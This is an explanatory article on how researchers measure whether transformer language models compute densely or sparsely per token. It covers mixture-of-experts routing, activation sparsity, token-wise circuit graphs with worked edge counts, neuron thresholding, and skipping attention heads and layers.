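# Dense or Sparse Computation per Token in Transformer Language Models: How It Is Estimated and What the Estimates Show

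## What it means for a language model to compute densely or sparsely

Computation density is how much of a language model's computation is needed to reproduce its prediction for one token, the word or word fragment that is its basic unit of text. Current models carry out billions of arithmetic operations for every token. A model computes densely if most of those operations shape the prediction, and sparsely if a small share of them would give nearly the same prediction on their own. Researchers have reached different conclusions about which description fits. *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) concluded that processing is generally dense, while *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, May 2026) reported pervasive sparsity. Some of the confusion in this field arises because "sparse" is used for several different claims, each of which can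 be true or false independently of the others.

### One forward pass

In each run, called a forward pass, a language model takes the tokens so far and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens for Gemma 4, a family of models with openly available weights. After "The capital of France is", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over the other tokens. To write text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again.

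Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer's computation as a series of additions. The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Each layer then reads from these vectors and adds its output to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector that the layers update the residual stream.

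A layer has two parts. The attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. At a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and for each earlier one, then adds a correspondingly weighted mix of information from those positions to the current vector. Heads are the only components that move information from one token to another. The second part, the feed-forward or MLP block, handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers (typically four times as long, according to Elhage and colleagues), passes each number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original length. A neuron is one of the numbers in the longer list, after the nonlinear function. The output of the block is a sum over neurons,

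$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u(x)\, w_u ,$$

where $n_u(x)$ is the activation of neuron $u$ for the input $x$ and $w_u$ is a vector that training has fixed. A neuron with an activation of zero adds nothing, and a computer that knew this beforehand could skip it.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, which gives a score for each vocabulary entry, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because every component only ever adds, the final vector is itself a plain sum:

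$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{token}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} (\text{head outputs}) + \sum_{\text{layers}} (\text{MLP outputs}).$$

This raises the question of which terms the prediction could do without. It is harder to answer than the formula suggests, because later layers read the vector that earlier layers have altered. Deleting an early term therefore changes many of the later ones too, so subtracting it at the end does not capture the full effect of removing it.

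### Nominal and effective computation

Nominal computation is all the computation the hardware executes, and effective computation is the part that the prediction depends on. A dense model uses practically all its weights for every token, whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a hard question, so the effective amount can't be inferred from the nominal amount.

Many recent models reduce the nominal amount by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, several smaller feed-forward networks, the experts, take the place of the single MLP block in a layer. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the usual form. A router scores each of the $n$ experts for the current vector $h$, and only the $k$ experts with the highest scores run:

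$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} g_i(h)\, E_i(h),$$

where $E_i$ is an expert and $g_i$ its weight in the sum. Such a model has two sizes, the total number of parameters in storage and the number active for one token.

Gemma 4 comes in a dense version, which uses all of its 31 billion parameters for each token, and a mixture-of-experts version, which uses 3.8 billion of its 26 billion, or about 15%. The router in the second version picks 8 of 128 experts, or about 6%, according to *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers* (2026). The share of active parameters is higher because other parts of the network, including an additional dense feed-forward block, run for every token. The mixture-of-experts version scores slightly lower than the dense one on MMLU Pro, a set of exam questions (82.6 against 85.2), but much lower on a test of retrieval from very long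 inputs (44.1 against 66.4). Larger open models use an even smaller share of their parameters. Google DeepMind lists DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and 49 billion active, about 3%.

The designers fix $k$ in advance and the router chooses only which experts run, so these percentages don't measure how much computation a token needs. In the first few layers of DeepSeek's model, a predefined hash function assigns experts using only the token's identity and not its context, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The active count can also include work that has no effect. In *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026), it includes two experts per mixture layer even when one of them receives a weight of zero. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) likewise defines active parameters as those used to process a token, whatever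 the resulting activations are.

Much of the computation inside the chosen experts is dispensable, at least by a lenient standard. In *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution*, Park, Gu and colleagues (2026) set the weakest neuron activations in each running expert to zero in eight existing models. The largest share they could zero while the model kept 95% of its average score on five benchmarks was 26.5% for the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, and 90.8% for the largest, Llama-4-Maverick, with 400 billion. So a model that already skips most of its weights can still do far more computation than it needs for these benchmarks. The standard is lenient because the benchmarks are mostly multiple choice, and a model can keep choosing correctly while its probabilities for ordinary text change considerably.

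Effective computation can also mean, more loosely, the least computation any model would need to get the token right. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) estimates this by finding the smallest model that reproduces each token of a reference text. When the text was a Qwen model's answers to mathematics and coding problems, a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters reproduced 92 to 95% of the tokens. This is good evidence that most tokens are easy to predict, but it does not show how a large model predicts them. A large model may well use thousands of components to make an easy prediction.

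### Four claims under one word

When researchers call a language model sparse, they may mean any of the following.

| Claim | What they count | Does it vary by token? |
|---|---|---|
| Few weights are nonzero | Entries in the model's matrices | No |
| Few neurons are active | Values after the nonlinear function in MLP blocks | Yes |
| Few connections matter | Contributions that the prediction needs, such as what one head moves between two positions | Yes |
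| Few learned features are active | Entries in a dictionary that a second network has learned from the model's activations | Yes |

The difference between sparse weights and sparse activations is clearest in models built to be sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every matrix to zero. In the sparsest of these models, about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, but 1 in 4 activations is. By contrast, mixture-of-experts models leave most of the network unused for any one token, but Gao and colleagues class them as weight-dense because almost none of their weights are zero.

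A model that relies on only a small set of connections for each token may still need all its weights across a large body of text, because different tokens can rely on different connections. In ordinary dense models, a single weight can take part in many computations and contribute differently to each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, and that this is much rarer in dense models.

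The number of active neurons also doesn't determine how many connections are important. Suppose that only 5% of the neurons in every MLP block are active for some token, but the prediction needs the output of every block. A researcher who treats each block's output as one connection will find that all of the MLP connections matter, even though the neurons are sparse. Conversely, all of a block's neurons can be active when the prediction doesn't need the block's output.

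A single neuron often responds to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one in *Towards Monosemanticity* that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspected superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. To recover the features, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They extracted 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons. Each feature is a direction across the neurons, so one active feature can coincide with hundreds of active neurons.

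A model can also have few active neurons without each one representing a single clean feature. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still mixed meanings. They explain why with a toy case of four equally likely situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in A, the model can predict the token with certainty in A but must otherwise split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss (the penalty that training minimises) of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires in both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The second loss is lower, so training favours the neuron that mixes meanings.

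### Ablation, circuits and the choices behind an estimate

Anyone with a copy of a model can count its zero weights, but finding out whether a connection matters takes an experiment. The standard one is ablation, in which the researcher replaces a unit's contribution with zero, its average value, or its value on another input, and observes how the output changes.

Ablation is also the main test for a circuit, a subgraph of the model that researchers think carries out one specific behaviour. Gao and colleagues found a circuit that determines whether a Python string should end in a single or a double quotation mark. Two neurons in an early MLP block detect the presence of a quotation mark and its kind. An attention head in a later layer then finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string. They tested circuits like this one in two ways. When they fixed everything outside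 the circuit at its average value, the model still performed the task, so the circuit is sufficient. Performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit, so it is also necessary. A subgraph can be sufficient without being necessary if the network has another way to produce the same answer.

Estimating the density of a whole prediction involves five choices. The researcher first chooses a unit to count, such as neurons, heads or connections. The second choice is how to rank the units. A model with $n$ units has $2^n$ possible subsets, far too many to try, so the researcher ranks units by a score that is quick to compute and approximates importance. The third choice is what to replace the low-ranked units with when removing them. The fourth is an error measure for comparing the reduced model with the full one, and the fifth is how to summarize the results at different sizes as a single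 figure.

The choice of error measure alone can change whether a model's computation counts as dense or sparse. Suppose the full model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.5 and the reduced model gives the same token 0.9. The reduction causes no error if we check only whether the top token stays the same, but a large one if we compare the probabilities. Text sampled from the reduced model would be far more repetitive.

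Park and colleagues rank the neurons inside the active experts by the size of their activations, replace the weakest with zeros, and report the share of neurons they can remove before the benchmark score drops by 5%. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec and colleagues also rank by size and replace with zeros, but they count connections, compare probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and average the error over all subgraph sizes. The same model could therefore appear very sparse under one procedure and fairly dense under the other, even if both are carried out correctly.

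### Why researchers ask

The question matters most directly for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a network has learned. Elhage and colleagues hoped that this work would help explain safety problems in models and perhaps anticipate new ones. Researchers who analyse circuits assume that a small part of the network accounts for a behaviour. If ordinary predictions draw on most of the network, a small circuit may correctly describe how the model does one narrow task but be a poor guide to what it does the rest of the time.

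Engineers have a more practical interest, because they could skip computation that does not affect the output. They tend to save less than the sparsity would suggest. Park and colleagues built a system that skips inactive neurons, and it ran the expert layers up to 2.5 times as fast but the whole model only up to 1.2 times as fast. An expert in these models involves three matrix multiplications that take similar amounts of computation, and the system must complete the first to determine which neurons are inactive. Even skipping the other two entirely could therefore speed up an expert at most threefold, and it would not speed up attention or the rest of the model.

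Whether language models compute densely or sparsely bears on an older dispute in cognitive science. Linguists have traditionally modelled knowledge of language as a system of symbolic rules, in which a few discrete operations produce each sentence. Neural networks seem instead to distribute every piece of knowledge over many units. Kervadec and colleagues argue that the two pictures might be reconcilable if language models rely on sparse subgraphs in everyday processing. Sparsity would be only a first step, since a small subgraph can still compute something that no linguist would recognise as a rule. Kervadec and colleagues also suggest that density could measure linguistic complexity, if it varies with properties of the sentence.

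## Choosing what to count

Any estimate of computation density is a fraction, and the unit counted determines its denominator. In both their 2026 studies, Kervadec and colleagues count the edges of a graph that represents one forward pass. A transformer builds its vectors by addition, so each term in a sum can be treated as a separate edge.

### A graph with nodes for every token position

The design follows Ferrando and Voita (2024), who set it out in *Information Flow Routes*. Write $h_i^l$ for the vector at token position $i$ as it enters layer $l$, in a model with $H$ heads per layer. The attention block adds one vector for every head $k$ and every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and the MLP block then adds one more:

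$$z_i^l = h_i^l + \sum_{k=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{i} \phi_{i \leftarrow j}^{l,k}, \qquad h_i^{l+1} = z_i^l + \text{mlp}_l(z_i^l).$$

Here $\phi_{i \leftarrow j}^{l,k}$ is what head $k$ moves from position $j$ to position $i$. It equals the vector at $j$ times a fixed matrix, scaled by the head's attention weight for $j$.

Every $h$ and every $z$ is a node, and every term on the right-hand side of an equation is an edge into the node on the left. In a model with two heads, the third token of a sentence has six attention edges per layer (two heads times three source positions). It also has one MLP edge and two residual edges, which carry its existing vector past the attention block and then past the MLP block.

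These edges involve very different amounts of computation. A residual edge only copies a vector, whereas an MLP edge is an entire block with all its neurons. An attention edge is a small part of what one head does. It leaves out the comparisons between tokens that produce the attention weights, because Ferrando and Voita treat those weights as constants for each prediction. They also observe that MLP blocks generally get higher importance scores than heads, which they expected because the graph splits attention into many pieces and leaves the MLP block whole.

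### Graphs that merge the positions

Similar equations give far fewer edges when the graph doesn't separate token positions. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) counts two edges in the first block plus three for each head, one each for the query and key, which determine where the head attends, and the value, which determines what it copies. A first block with 32 heads therefore has 98 edges, however long the input is. In the token-wise graph, the last of 100 tokens alone has 3,203 edges in that block.

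Most research on circuits uses this coarser kind of graph. In *Query Circuits* (2025), each node is an attention head or an MLP block, and an edge connects each component to every later one that reads its output. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition in locating circuits, gives the same kinds of node as typical. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a block in layer 30 reads the output of a head in layer 1 directly, and that link gets its own edge. The token-wise graph has no such long-range edges, so the same information travels along the residual edges of every layer in between.

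In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) give the query, key and value of each head separate incoming edges. The size of their graph for a model with 32 layers of 32 heads is a matter of arithmetic. Layer $l$ can read $u_l = 33(l-1)+1$ earlier outputs, namely the token embedding and 33 components from each earlier layer. Each of the layer's 96 head inputs has an edge from all of them, the MLP block also reads the 32 heads in its own layer, and the final output reads everything:

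$$\sum_{l=1}^{32}\big[\,96\,u_l + (u_l + 32)\,\big] + 1{,}057 = 1{,}592{,}881 .$$

The same rule applied to 40 layers of 40 heads gives 3.88 million, the count Bhaskar and colleagues report for CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code.

Small decisions about what counts as a node also change the total number of edges. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) counts 15 edges in a tiny transformer with two attention blocks, or 23 if the query and key computations are nodes too. A circuit of three of the original edges would be 20% of the first graph and 13% of the second.

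Merging positions can make a computation look denser than it is, because a connection that matters at one position must then be kept at all of them. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. They gave GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which it should complete with a later year. Circuits that could include a connection at some positions and not others needed orders of magnitude fewer connections to be about as faithful as merged circuits.

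Haklay and colleagues' graph has a copy of each component at every position, and it keeps the long-range edges and the separate query, key and value inputs. For Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, it contains 25.7 million edges on average for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which is about 15 tokens long. For 15 tokens and the same numbers of layers and heads, Kervadec and colleagues' graph would contain about 121,000 edges. A thousandth of the edges would then be 25,700 in the first graph and 121 in the second.

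### The edge count for 100 tokens

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec and colleagues report that the graph for a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges when the input is 100 tokens long. They give only the totals, but a short calculation reproduces both.

Position $i$ has $i$ sources, itself included. Over 100 positions that makes $100 \times 101/2 = 5{,}050$ pairs per head. In the last layer, only the final token's vector matters, because the model predicts the next token from that vector alone. The other 99 positions still act as sources there, but nothing reads what the last layer would add to them. The counts are therefore

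$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{attention:}\quad & 32 \times 5{,}050 \times 31 + 32 \times 100 = 5{,}012{,}800\\
\text{MLP:}\quad & 100 \times 31 + 1 = 3{,}101\\
\text{residual:}\quad & 2 \times 3{,}101 = 6{,}202
\end{aligned}
$$

which add up to 5,022,103. The nodes are the 100 initial vectors, two more per position in each of the first 31 layers, and two for the final token in the last layer: $100 + 6{,}200 + 2 = 6{,}302$.

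Attention edges make up 99.8% of this graph. Trace size is the share of all edges that are kept, so it almost entirely reflects how many attention edges are kept, unless the trace has a very different mix of edges from the graph.

### What 0.1% of the graph contains

The traces do have a very different mix of edge types. Kervadec and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the edges are enough to recover the model's most likely next token. They select these edges by following large contributions backwards from the final token, and call the resulting trace the minimal core. In Qwen3-14B-Base, one of the ten models they studied, roughly 50% of the core's edges are attention edges, 30% residual and 20% MLP.

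The following numbers are calculated by applying those proportions to the 100-token example and are not a published result. They are only an illustration, since the example does not use Qwen3-14B and the study's inputs averaged 40 words.

| Edge type | Full graph | In a trace of 0.1% | Share of that type kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 5,012,800 | 2,511 | 0.05% |
| Residual | 6,202 | 1,507 | 24% |
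| MLP | 3,101 | 1,004 | 32% |
| All | 5,022,103 | 5,022 | 0.1% |

The core would contain about a thousand MLP edges, nearly a third of all the MLP computation in the forward pass, whereas a random 0.1% of the graph would contain about three. So the sparsity here is mostly in attention, as Kervadec and colleagues say of the core.

The MLP blocks' share of the parameters in a transformer's layers can be calculated from the sizes of the matrices. If the residual vector has $d$ numbers and the MLP block expands it by the typical factor of four, the block's two matrices contain $8d^2$ parameters. In the standard design, the attention block's query, key, value and output matrices contain $4d^2$ in total, so MLP blocks account for two thirds of the parameters in the layers.

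Each MLP edge multiplies one position's vector by all of a block's weights. Keeping 32% of the MLP edges therefore requires about 22% of all the multiplications by weights in the layers, before adding any for attention. The 0.05% figure for attention edges understates their computation, because a head must compare a token with every earlier position to compute even one attention weight.

Parameters are harder to count because a block uses the same weights at every position. The trace's 1,004 edges would fit into 11 layers if they were MLP edges covering all 100 positions in as few layers as possible, but they could also be spread across all 32. Depending on the arrangement, the MLP blocks in the trace would contain between 23% and 67% of the parameters in the layers. Reading "0.1%" as the proportion of the model in use would therefore understate it by a factor of more than 200.

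### Longer inputs have larger denominators

The factor of 200 depends on the length of the input, since the number of attention edges grows with its square and the number of MLP edges only in proportion to it. With $L$ layers and $n$ tokens, the graph has roughly $LHn^2/2$ edges in all, of which about $Ln$ are MLP edges. If a trace keeps a share $s$ of all edges and a fraction $m$ of the kept edges are MLP edges, the share of MLP edges it keeps is about

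$$\frac{m\,s\,LHn^2/2}{Ln} = \frac{m\,s\,H\,n}{2}.$$

In the example, this is $0.2 \times 0.001 \times 32 \times 100 / 2 = 0.32$. With 50 tokens it falls to 0.16, even though the trace size and the mix of edges are the same.

With 1,000 tokens, the formula gives an impossible share above 1, so the mix would have to change. The graph would have 496.6 million edges, and 0.1% of them would be about 497,000. That is more than five times the number of MLP and residual edges combined, so a "0.1%" trace could include all of them. Trace sizes from short texts therefore can't simply be applied to long documents.

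A longer input can also make an unchanged computation look sparser. The example model has 1,271,053 edges for 50 tokens. If a prediction needed 1,271 of them, the trace size would be 0.1%, but if it needed the same number for 100 tokens, the trace size would be 0.025%.

This affects comparisons between the two studies by Kervadec and colleagues. The inputs in *Sparse or Dense?* average 20 words, half as many as in the later study, so a given trace size represents only about a quarter as many edges in the same model. Length also affects comparisons within *Sparse or Dense?*, which relates density to a token's position in a text. Kervadec and colleagues gave models prompts of 10 to 15 words and had them write 30 more tokens. The number of edges in the graph increases more than eightfold between the 15th token and the 45th, which could account for part of any downward trend in density along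 a text.

### Splitting the MLP blocks

Attention accounts for 99.8% of the graph's edges only because the researchers split attention into heads and token pairs but left MLP blocks whole. They could have split the blocks into neurons too. If the residual vector has 4,096 numbers, a fourfold expansion gives each block 16,384 neurons. Replacing each of the 3,101 MLP edges with one edge per neuron would add about 50.8 million edges and reduce attention's share to 9%.

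When the blocks aren't divided into neurons, the 1,004 MLP edges in the illustrative core represent 16.4 million neuron activations, and the edge count is the same no matter how many of those activations are zero. Researchers have to count neurons to find out how many are zero. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) counts neurons, and it also tests its method for scoring importance on edges between larger components.

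Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) propose a way to convert between units in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits. They treat including a component as including all its outgoing edges. If a circuit includes only some of the coordinates in a component's output, each outgoing edge counts in proportion:

$$|\mathcal{C}| = \sum_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{C}} \frac{|N_u \cap N_{\mathcal{C}}|}{|N_u|},$$

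where $N_u$ is the set of coordinates in the output of component $u$ and $N_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the set in the circuit. A component with 40 outgoing edges and a quarter of its coordinates in the circuit therefore counts as 10 edges. Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, although they are not the hidden neurons inside an MLP block.

By this measure, circuits made of whole components do much worse than circuits made of edges. Mueller and colleagues tested circuits on a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the right name. They scored the circuits by how far their behaviour was from the full model's across a range of sizes, with 0 as the best score. One fast ranking method scored 0.38 when it selected components and 0.03 when it selected edges, while random selection scored 0.75. They think the likely reason is that every component brings many edges with it,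 so circuits made of components can't be as sparse.

The conversion puts different circuits on one scale, but it does not measure how much computation they use. In the 32-head example, an MLP block has 64 times as many parameters as one head, yet an edge from either counts the same. The numbers in the table below are for that model with 32 layers and an input of 100 tokens.

| Unit | What counts as one | Denominator | What the count hides |
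|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | An attention block and the MLP block after it | 32 | Which heads, neurons and positions matter inside the layer |
| Attention head | One head at all positions | 1,024 | Which tokens the head reads from, and all MLP computation |
| MLP neuron | One hidden coordinate in an MLP block, at one position | 16,384 per block, if the residual vector has 4,096 numbers | Attention, and whether the prediction needs the block's output |
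| Edge between components | One component's output as a later component reads it, with positions merged | 1,592,881 for any input length | The positions at which the connection matters |
| Token-wise edge | One term in the sum that forms one token's vector | 5,022,103, growing roughly with the square of input length | Sparsity among neurons, differences in cost between edges, and how heads choose where to look |
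| Weight | One entry in a matrix | All the model's parameters, for any input | Which weights a particular prediction relies on |
| Learned feature | One entry in a dictionary that a second network has learned | The size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses | Whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct |

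## Counting active neurons and skipping heads and layers

The token-wise graph treats each MLP block as a single edge, so researchers need a separate count to find out how much of the computation inside a block matters. Neurons whose activation is exactly zero are the easiest to count, because leaving them out can't change the prediction and researchers don't have to choose an error measure. A neuron with a nonzero activation may still make no practical difference, so the number of nonzero neurons is an upper limit on how many a prediction needs.

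### Exact zeros

Whether a model's neurons output exact zeros depends on its activation function. The ReLU, which was common in earlier transformers, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Before training, when the weights are random, about half of its inputs are negative, so about half the neurons output zero.

Training greatly increases the share of activations that are zero. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) tracked this share in T5-Base, a model that learns to fill in missing stretches of text and has 3,072 neurons in each of its 24 MLP blocks. By the end of training, only 2.7% of activations were nonzero on average, or about 83 neurons per block. The nonzero share ranged from 1.1% in the sparsest block to 12.0% in the densest.

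A small number of active neurons is weak evidence that a task, including language modeling, needs little computation. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on random labels, which gave it nothing meaningful to learn, yet in every layer fewer than 10% of the neurons were active. Sparsity also appeared when the images were random noise, and when the classifier never saw the same example twice. The researchers suspect that the training process itself causes the sparsity, and they show that in a simplified model the first training steps push activations down.

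A few recent models use the squared ReLU, which squares positive inputs and, like the ordinary ReLU, sets negative ones to zero. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured one of these models, Nemotron-H-8B, which combines attention, MLP and Mamba blocks. On average, 92.73% of its MLP activations were zero, and the average was at least 91.76% in each of 256 batches of text. In a transformer with 162 million parameters, the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82% during training.

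Developers can push the share much higher by penalising activity. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained models with ReLUs and added an L1 penalty to the usual loss, which is proportional to the average absolute activation:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \cdot \text{mean}\,|n_u(x)| .$$

In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fewer than 30 of the 5,632 neurons per layer (about 0.5%) were nonzero on average. The token with the most nonzero neurons in a layer often had more than ten times that layer's average. The model scored 46.2% on average across seven benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for a same-sized model without the penalty.

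The model without the penalty had 911 active neurons per layer. (Cetin and colleagues describe this as "more than 20% sparsity", but 911 of 5,632 would leave 84% at zero.) Two models with the same amount of training data and nearly the same scores differed about thirtyfold in active neurons. The count depends partly on the text, but also heavily on how developers train the model.

### Setting a cutoff when nothing is zero

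Most current models use smooth functions, usually SiLU or GELU, inside a gated MLP block. The block multiplies its input $x$ by two matrices, passes one of the results through the smooth function $\sigma$, and multiplies the two results entry by entry:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_d\,\big[(W_u x) \odot \sigma(W_g x)\big].$$

The products in square brackets are the neurons' activations, and $\sigma(W_g x)$ is called the gate. For an input of −3, ReLU returns 0, SiLU returns −0.14 and GELU returns −0.004. Activations in models that use SiLU or GELU are almost never exactly zero, so researchers have to decide which ones are small enough to drop.

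They can drop every activation below a fixed threshold, which they usually set on sample text so as to reach a target share of zeros. They can also keep a fixed number of the largest activations. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, use a third rule, which keeps the smallest set $S$ of neurons that accounts for a share $p$ of the total:

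$$\sum_{u \in S} |n_u(x)| \;\ge\; p \sum_{u} |n_u(x)| .$$

Suppose a block has eight neurons with absolute activations of 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.03, which add up to 10. With $p = 0.9$, the rule keeps the first three, which add up to 9, and drops the other five. If all eight activations were 1.25, it would keep all of them, because seven add up to only 8.75. The same $p$ can therefore drop many neurons for one token and none for another.

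Szatkowski and colleagues applied the rule with the same $p$ in every layer. They set the dropped activations to zero during the run, scored the model on nine benchmarks, recorded the average share of zeros, and repeated the test with other values of $p$. They define a model's critical sparsity as the highest share of zeros at which it kept at least 99% of its original accuracy. The table gives their results for neurons. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how many neurons remain in an average layer of the pretrained model.

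| Model | Neurons per layer | Critical sparsity, pretrained | Critical sparsity, instruction-tuned | Neurons left per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 6,912 | 50.2% | 50.0% | 3,400 |
| Gemma3-4B | 10,240 | 58.6% | 62.8% | 4,200 |
| Gemma3-12B | 15,360 | 69.5% | 78.8% | 4,700 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21,504 | 74.1% | 84.1% | 5,600 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 8,192 | 44.4% | 45.0% | 4,600 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 8,192 | 49.6% | 58.1% | 4,100 |
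| Llama3.1-8B | 14,336 | 51.9% | 62.0% | 6,900 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4,864 | 46.5% | 43.9% | 2,600 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8,960 | 50.5% | 52.9% | 4,400 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11,008 | 71.2% | 59.8% | 3,200 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18,944 | 61.0% | 60.0% | 7,400 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13,824 | 71.7% | 69.4% | 3,900 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27,648 | 65.7% | 68.8% | 9,500 |

Larger models tend to tolerate a higher share of zero activations, though the Qwen figures fluctuate. They can still need more active neurons in total. Gemma3-27B tolerates a much higher share of zeros than Gemma3-1B, but it needs more neurons in each layer and has 62 layers instead of 26. Across all layers, it needs roughly 345,000 neurons per token, compared with 89,000 for Gemma3-1B. When Li and colleagues widened T5, the percentage of nonzero activations also fell while their number rose.

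Szatkowski and colleagues also report that instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, makes larger models more tolerant. That holds for the larger Gemma and Llama models, but four of the six Qwen models became less tolerant.

The result also depends on which vector the researcher sparsifies. In Gemma3-1B, the critical sparsity is 50% for the neuron activations but only 23% for the gate. A small gate value doesn't guarantee a small activation, because the block multiplies it by another number. For example, a gate value of 0.1 multiplied by 20 gives 2, while a gate value of 1 multiplied by 0.5 gives 0.5, so a rule based only on the gate would drop the neuron with the larger activation.

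These estimates could be too low or too high. They use the same $p$ in every layer, and a rule tuned to each layer might drop more neurons at the same accuracy, so Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds. But seven of the nine benchmarks are multiple choice, which makes the accuracy test easier to pass. The critical sparsity also varied considerably between benchmarks, so a particular task may tolerate less sparsity than the average.

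More recent thresholding methods still reduce these models' accuracy. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several that zero the small entries of the vector each matrix multiplies, in both attention and MLP blocks. With half the entries zeroed, a method called TEAL reduced average accuracy on six benchmarks from 55.3% to 47.5% for Llama3-8B and from 57.7% to 54.2% for Qwen3-8B. Xu and colleagues zeroed entries for every token, but TEAL normally exempts a few of the prompt's tokens, so TEAL's usual losses may be smaller.

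On a different set of five benchmarks, Llama3-8B scored between 69.6% and 71.0% with four newer methods at the same sparsity, and 72.0% with Xu and colleagues' own method. The losses at 50% sparsity are consistent with the earlier results for Llama3.1-8B, whose critical sparsity was only 39% when Szatkowski and colleagues made both the neurons and the MLP blocks' input vectors sparse.

### Skipping attention heads

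Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deja Vu*, looked for heads as well as neurons that a model could skip. They ran each input twice through models with 30, 66 and 175 billion parameters from OPT, an older family that uses ReLUs. They recorded which heads and neurons produced large outputs in the first run, and used only those in the second. The two runs gave similar predictions or scores even when the second skipped up to 80% of the heads and 95% of the MLP neurons. On average, the model could skip about 85% of the parameters in the attention and MLP blocks for a given input.

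Sparsity is more surprising in attention heads than in ReLU neurons because a head has no function that sets its output to zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that many heads contribute little because they spread their attention almost evenly over the text. In their example, a sentence about a shipping company's vehicles breaks off after "like car and", and the model should predict "truck". Two heads concentrate on "like" and "shipping", while a third attends to everything about equally and can be left out without affecting the prediction.

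The two-run test saves no computation, because the first run uses the whole model. To make skipping practical, Liu and colleagues trained a small network for each block to predict which heads or neurons it would need. With these predictors, OPT-175B kept its average accuracy up to 75% sparsity and generated text 1.8 to 2 times as fast as with a leading optimised implementation. Accuracy fell even at 50% sparsity when they chose heads and neurons using only the token's initial vector, which contains no context, so the parts a token needs evidently depend on the surrounding text.

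The 95% figure for neurons does not apply to models with smooth activation functions. Liu and colleagues skipped only 30% of BLOOM's neurons because it has a different activation function, along with 50% of its heads. Llama3.1-8B's critical sparsity of 52% is a better guide to current models of that size.

### Leaving out whole layers

A layer usually changes the residual stream only slightly. From the second layer of OPT-175B onwards, Liu and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between the vectors in consecutive layers, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The vector is much longer than what any one block adds to it. A layer that changes the vector slightly may still matter, however, because small changes can add up. If every layer turned the vector in a new, unrelated direction, the similarity after 50 layers would be about $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$.

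*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad et al., 2024) tested layers more directly by deleting single layers or swapping neighbouring ones without retraining the model. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. Removing early or final layers did the most damage, and the middle layers were much more robust. Swapping two layers should have been far more harmful if each layer depended strictly on the exact output of the one before. But the models still lost some accuracy, so most of these layers were doing something useful.

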